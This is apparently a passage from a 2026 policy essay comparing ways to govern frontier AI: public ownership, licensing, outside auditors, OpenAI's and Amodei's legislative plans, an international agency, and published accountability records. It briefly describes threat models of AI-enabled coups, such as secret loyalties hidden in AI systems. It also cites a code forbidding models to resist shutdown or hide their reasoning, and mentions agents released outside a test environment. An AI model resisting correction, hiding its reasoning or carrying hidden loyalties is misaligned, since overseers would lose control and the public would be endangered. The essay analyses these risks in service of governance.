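Partial ownership would be cheaper. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. Days later President Trump said that a government stake in the companies would be "a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a stake to officials for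 months. A stake could benefit OpenAI, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it.

A stake doesn't necessarily bring control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent holding, and that the government got no board seat when it bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Even half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not be enough to elect a director against its co-founders' wishes, so Sanders's bill would have to override the company's voting rules. A golden share, which carries special rights, could give the government more control for much less money. Kim Sung-jae's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety.

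An owner also loses money when it stops a product. If a public fund held half of a $1.8 trillion company, delaying a model for safety reasons would cost the fund $90 billion if the share price fell by 10 percent. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes that any public stake come with no immunity from antitrust, liability or safety rules. That would prevent legal favours, but the government would still have a financial reason to allow the model's release.

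### AI-enabled coups

David Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans with Chinese-style social controls. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that Sanders's and Trump's plans, despite their different aims, could both turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control".

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how control of AI could become control of a country in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, and enough refusals can defeat a coup. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far fewer people. The three researchers describe three main dangers:

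- a leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally;
- someone could hide secret loyalties in systems that others later rely on, for example in the army;
- a small group could keep the most useful capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, to itself.

A single national AI project would make the last of these much more likely, because no rival would have comparable systems to detect or resist misuse. But Davidson and his co-authors worry about company executives as well as heads of state. An unelected executive whose company got far enough ahead might try the same thing, so their argument doesn't favour leaving things as they are.

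Supporters of public ownership can reply that Congress and the courts watch public agencies more closely than anyone watches private laboratories. This is formally true, but such oversight would be a weak protection if the president's appointees ran a public laboratory and kept its best systems secret.

The risk of a coup is much lower when the state licenses several AI developers than when it owns one. A government that owns a laboratory can tell it what to build and whom to serve, while one that can only refuse licences has no model of its own to use against its opponents. It could still abuse its power over licences, for instance by refusing one to a company that criticised the president, but the company could challenge the refusal in court.

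### Licensing

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion essay, bases its case for licensing on company law. Shareholders can't lose more than they invest. The state grants them this privilege because it assumes that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm their company does. After an explosion at a chemical plant, insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so a public authority has to be able to stop the activity beforehand.

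Dario Amodei made a related argument in June, comparing AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. 杨 reports in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署* that Amodei wanted compulsory outside tests and wanted the government to have the power to block or restrict models with unacceptable risks.

In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer warns that licences and long reviews protect existing companies, encourage cronyism and eventually produce a regulated monopoly. A few years ago, most of the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If a licence cost $20 million a year in tests and lawyers, it would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer earning $10 billion and 40 percent from one earning $50 million.

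Congress could avoid much of this by exempting small companies, but a small company may be able to train a dangerous model once training gets cheap enough. Basing the exemption on what a model can do would be better. Developers with weak models would then not need a licence, and the government could subsidise the tests for a small company with a strong model.

### Companies with outside auditors

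Supporters of company responsibility cite companies' expertise and speed, as the Trump administration does. In September, for example, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code for its own models and gave the public six weeks to comment. Under the code, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their tasks without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

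An outside auditor could check whether the models obey such a code, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

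The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than detecting hidden behavior in a model. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the usual stories about Enron because it compares similar companies under different rules.

Auditors' concern for their reputations, which companies could cite as a safeguard, did not protect Enron's shareholders. They had already lost their money by the time Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the evaluators inside AI companies lack three things that make bank supervision work: independent pay, agreed steps for escalating from a question to an order, and the power to act at the end. A supervisor also has to be willing to use that power. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit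 Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Laws that Congress could write

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law that would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a permanent agency with more money, better pay and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts, developers would have to let it test their most capable models before release. They would also have to hire auditors every year to check that they were following their own safety frameworks. Amodei's plan of 30 November goes much further. The details of his plan in this table come mainly from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

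| Question | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | CAISI before release, and assessors it certifies at intervals | Government agencies or licensed private testers |
| Can the government block a release? | No | Yes, if capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Can it block training? | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Must a developer wait before using a new model to improve later ones? | No | Yes, for 60 to 90 days |
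| What happens to stricter state laws on frontier safety? | Federal law overrides them | They remain possible |
| Does following the rules protect a developer from lawsuits? | Not completely | No |

OpenAI argues that the government should build CAISI's expertise before giving it more to do, and that several groups of experts are safer than a single gatekeeper. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

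This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own principles. The company writes that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab", but every lab would keep the final decision on its own releases. Because of the deadline, Congress would also make releases easier if it cut CAISI's budget. OpenAI can fairly reply that an agency without enough experts would make poor use of a veto, and that Congress could add one later. But OpenAI also sees early signs of AI speeding up its own development, and if that is happening, a veto added later may come too late.

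The closest thing to a block is a rule that bars federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that did badly in the evaluation would apparently still qualify.

Both developers have an interest in the rules they propose. OpenAI would gain from a single national rule and from tighter chip controls on its Chinese rivals. Amodei wants to stop chip shipments to China, remote access to data centres by users in China, and distillation of American models, all of which would protect Anthropic's lead. Any of these measures may be good policy even if it helps its sponsor, so whether a company benefits from its plan is less informative than what a regulator could do to that company under it. A regulator could embarrass OpenAI under OpenAI's plan, but could stop Anthropic's next model from going ahead under Amodei's.

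Some critics think even that is too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Amodei answers that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A ban would also need a test that can identify a forbidden system before anyone has trained it.

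In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal wants a "productive and predictable" balance between AI companies and the state. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Companies could use their power to set standards before governments do, or to cut off weaker countries in a dispute. But Segal warns that foreign partners may stop trusting American technology if the US government oversteps.

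Washington's order in June, which cut off customers in allied countries overnight, supports that warning. But Segal recommends good relations with the companies and rules that support innovation, without naming anything a regulator should be able to stop. Segal also doesn't explain what the government should do if a company releases a dangerous model anyway.

### An international agency

In May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee superintelligence. It would inspect systems, restrict how developers used them and require audits. It would have considerably more power than OpenAI now wants Congress to give CAISI.

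The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. An agency for AI would probably count chips instead. Suppose a treaty covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at that threshold would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would use 42 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could look for a site that size in electricity records.

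This would get harder over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, about 3,300 chips and less than 5 megawatts would be enough for the same capability two years later. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites. Its inspectors would also have to test the models.

Even the IAEA can't stop a nuclear programme by itself. Its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI agency followed the same model, the two countries with the most advanced AI could veto any penalty against themselves.

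Governments failed when they first tried to put nuclear technology under international control. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only once an international authority and its inspections were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first. Each position made sense for the country that held it, much as the American and Chinese positions on AI do now. The 1968 treaty that spread nuclear inspections around the world let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them. Supporters of an AI agency can argue that this treaty was still worth having, but a similar bargain on AI would restrict the leading powers least.

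Others would rather copy CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly founded in 1954. A CERN for AI would build frontier models itself, and in the boldest versions nobody else would be allowed to. Its supporters argue that this would end the race, and that joint control would keep any one government from using the models alone. But whoever took control of the laboratory would have no rivals. Its members would also have to share the military and commercial secrets they most want to keep, which was much less of a problem with particle physics.

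A joint laboratory for safety research would be easier to agree on. OpenAI's blueprint suggests another modest start. The existing network of national AI safety institutes would develop common tests and eventually help governments check whether others are keeping agreed safeguards.

### Starting with publication

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that a developer could take next week without anyone's permission. They ask developers, investors, regulators and deployers to state publicly who inside the organisation can refuse a decision and who answers for it if it goes ahead. Each organisation should also state which outsiders check the decision, what those outsiders can do if they disagree, and what happens if AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone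 has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested such a power must say so.

Under the proposal, every important decision would have a named owner. A record made before anyone acts on the decision would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the decision could still be undone. The public would see a summary naming anyone who overrode a warning, but the objectors' names would remain confidential. Each AI agent would also need an owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

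A published record would show, for instance, who at OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and whether its foundation's safety committee took part. But people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. The four researchers would therefore judge the owner on how he made the decision, including whether he answered warnings in writing, rather than on how it turned out. They admit this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

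Each laboratory would also have a supervisor with an employee's access, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and could block a training run above a set amount of computing, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or a decision to let autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. This last power might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI decided to let those agents out.

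The third part is publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent review took. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and a single review team needs five months for each. The team finishes reviewing the first model five months after its completion and the sixth ten months after its completion, when the developer already has two newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog review debt. More reviewers could reduce it, and a quick review may still be a good one, so the ratio between the two times doesn't measure safety. Each laboratory would also have to declare in advance which checks it must complete before going further.

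The laboratories could publish their decision records, the two times and the rule on their own. A contract would then give the supervisor its power to stop, and legislation would come last. The contract's strictest terms would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign didn't fall behind.

None of this can stop a laboratory until there is a contract, and a laboratory facing an expensive halt could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and say that only a law will bind unwilling companies. They also expect many of the first answers to be fluent but impossible to check. They hope that customers and investors will favour laboratories that answer well, but customers have so far cared more about how useful a model is.

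Their case for starting small relies on fifty older mechanisms of control, from the football referee to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They labelled each with the part of the argument it illustrates. Fourteen mainly concern the power to refuse inside an organisation, thirteen outside checks, ten whether checking keeps pace, and five publicity. The other eight illustrate the whole argument.

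The labels don't record how a mechanism began or how well it worked, so they can't support the claim that nearly all the mechanisms started with one party acting alone. Some clearly didn't, since Soviet and American missile inspections came from a treaty, and four governments jointly wrote the charter that ruled out obeying orders as a defence at Nuremberg. Rules that one party adopted and nobody copied are also unlikely to appear on a list of famous mechanisms. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Developers can get useful ideas from the list, but they can't use it to judge how likely a small start is to grow into binding control.

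### Where the proposals really disagree

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model. They disagree mainly about whose mistakes or abuses to fear most. Thierer and Sacks worry more about the state, and Ackerman more about the companies. A law could address both fears by dividing the veto. For example, it could let an agency stop a model for 30 days on published grounds, then require a judge's approval to extend the halt. The agency could act quickly, but an official with a grudge would find it harder to keep a product off the market.

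They also disagree about how much time is left. OpenAI's plan to build up an agency before giving it more duties is sensible if there are ten years to do it. Anyone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two years should be willing to accept a clumsier veto now and rely less on a process that begins with voluntary publication.

The hardest disagreement is over whether rivals can prove that they are holding back. If they can't, a country that wants to be careful needs a lead over the others, which is why Amodei combines his speed limits with export controls. But if American developers waited the full 90 days for each new model and Chinese developers didn't wait at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two models. Export controls could prevent this only if they slowed Chinese developers by about as much. Even a plan that begins with American law may therefore need a way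 for developers in both countries to show that they are waiting.
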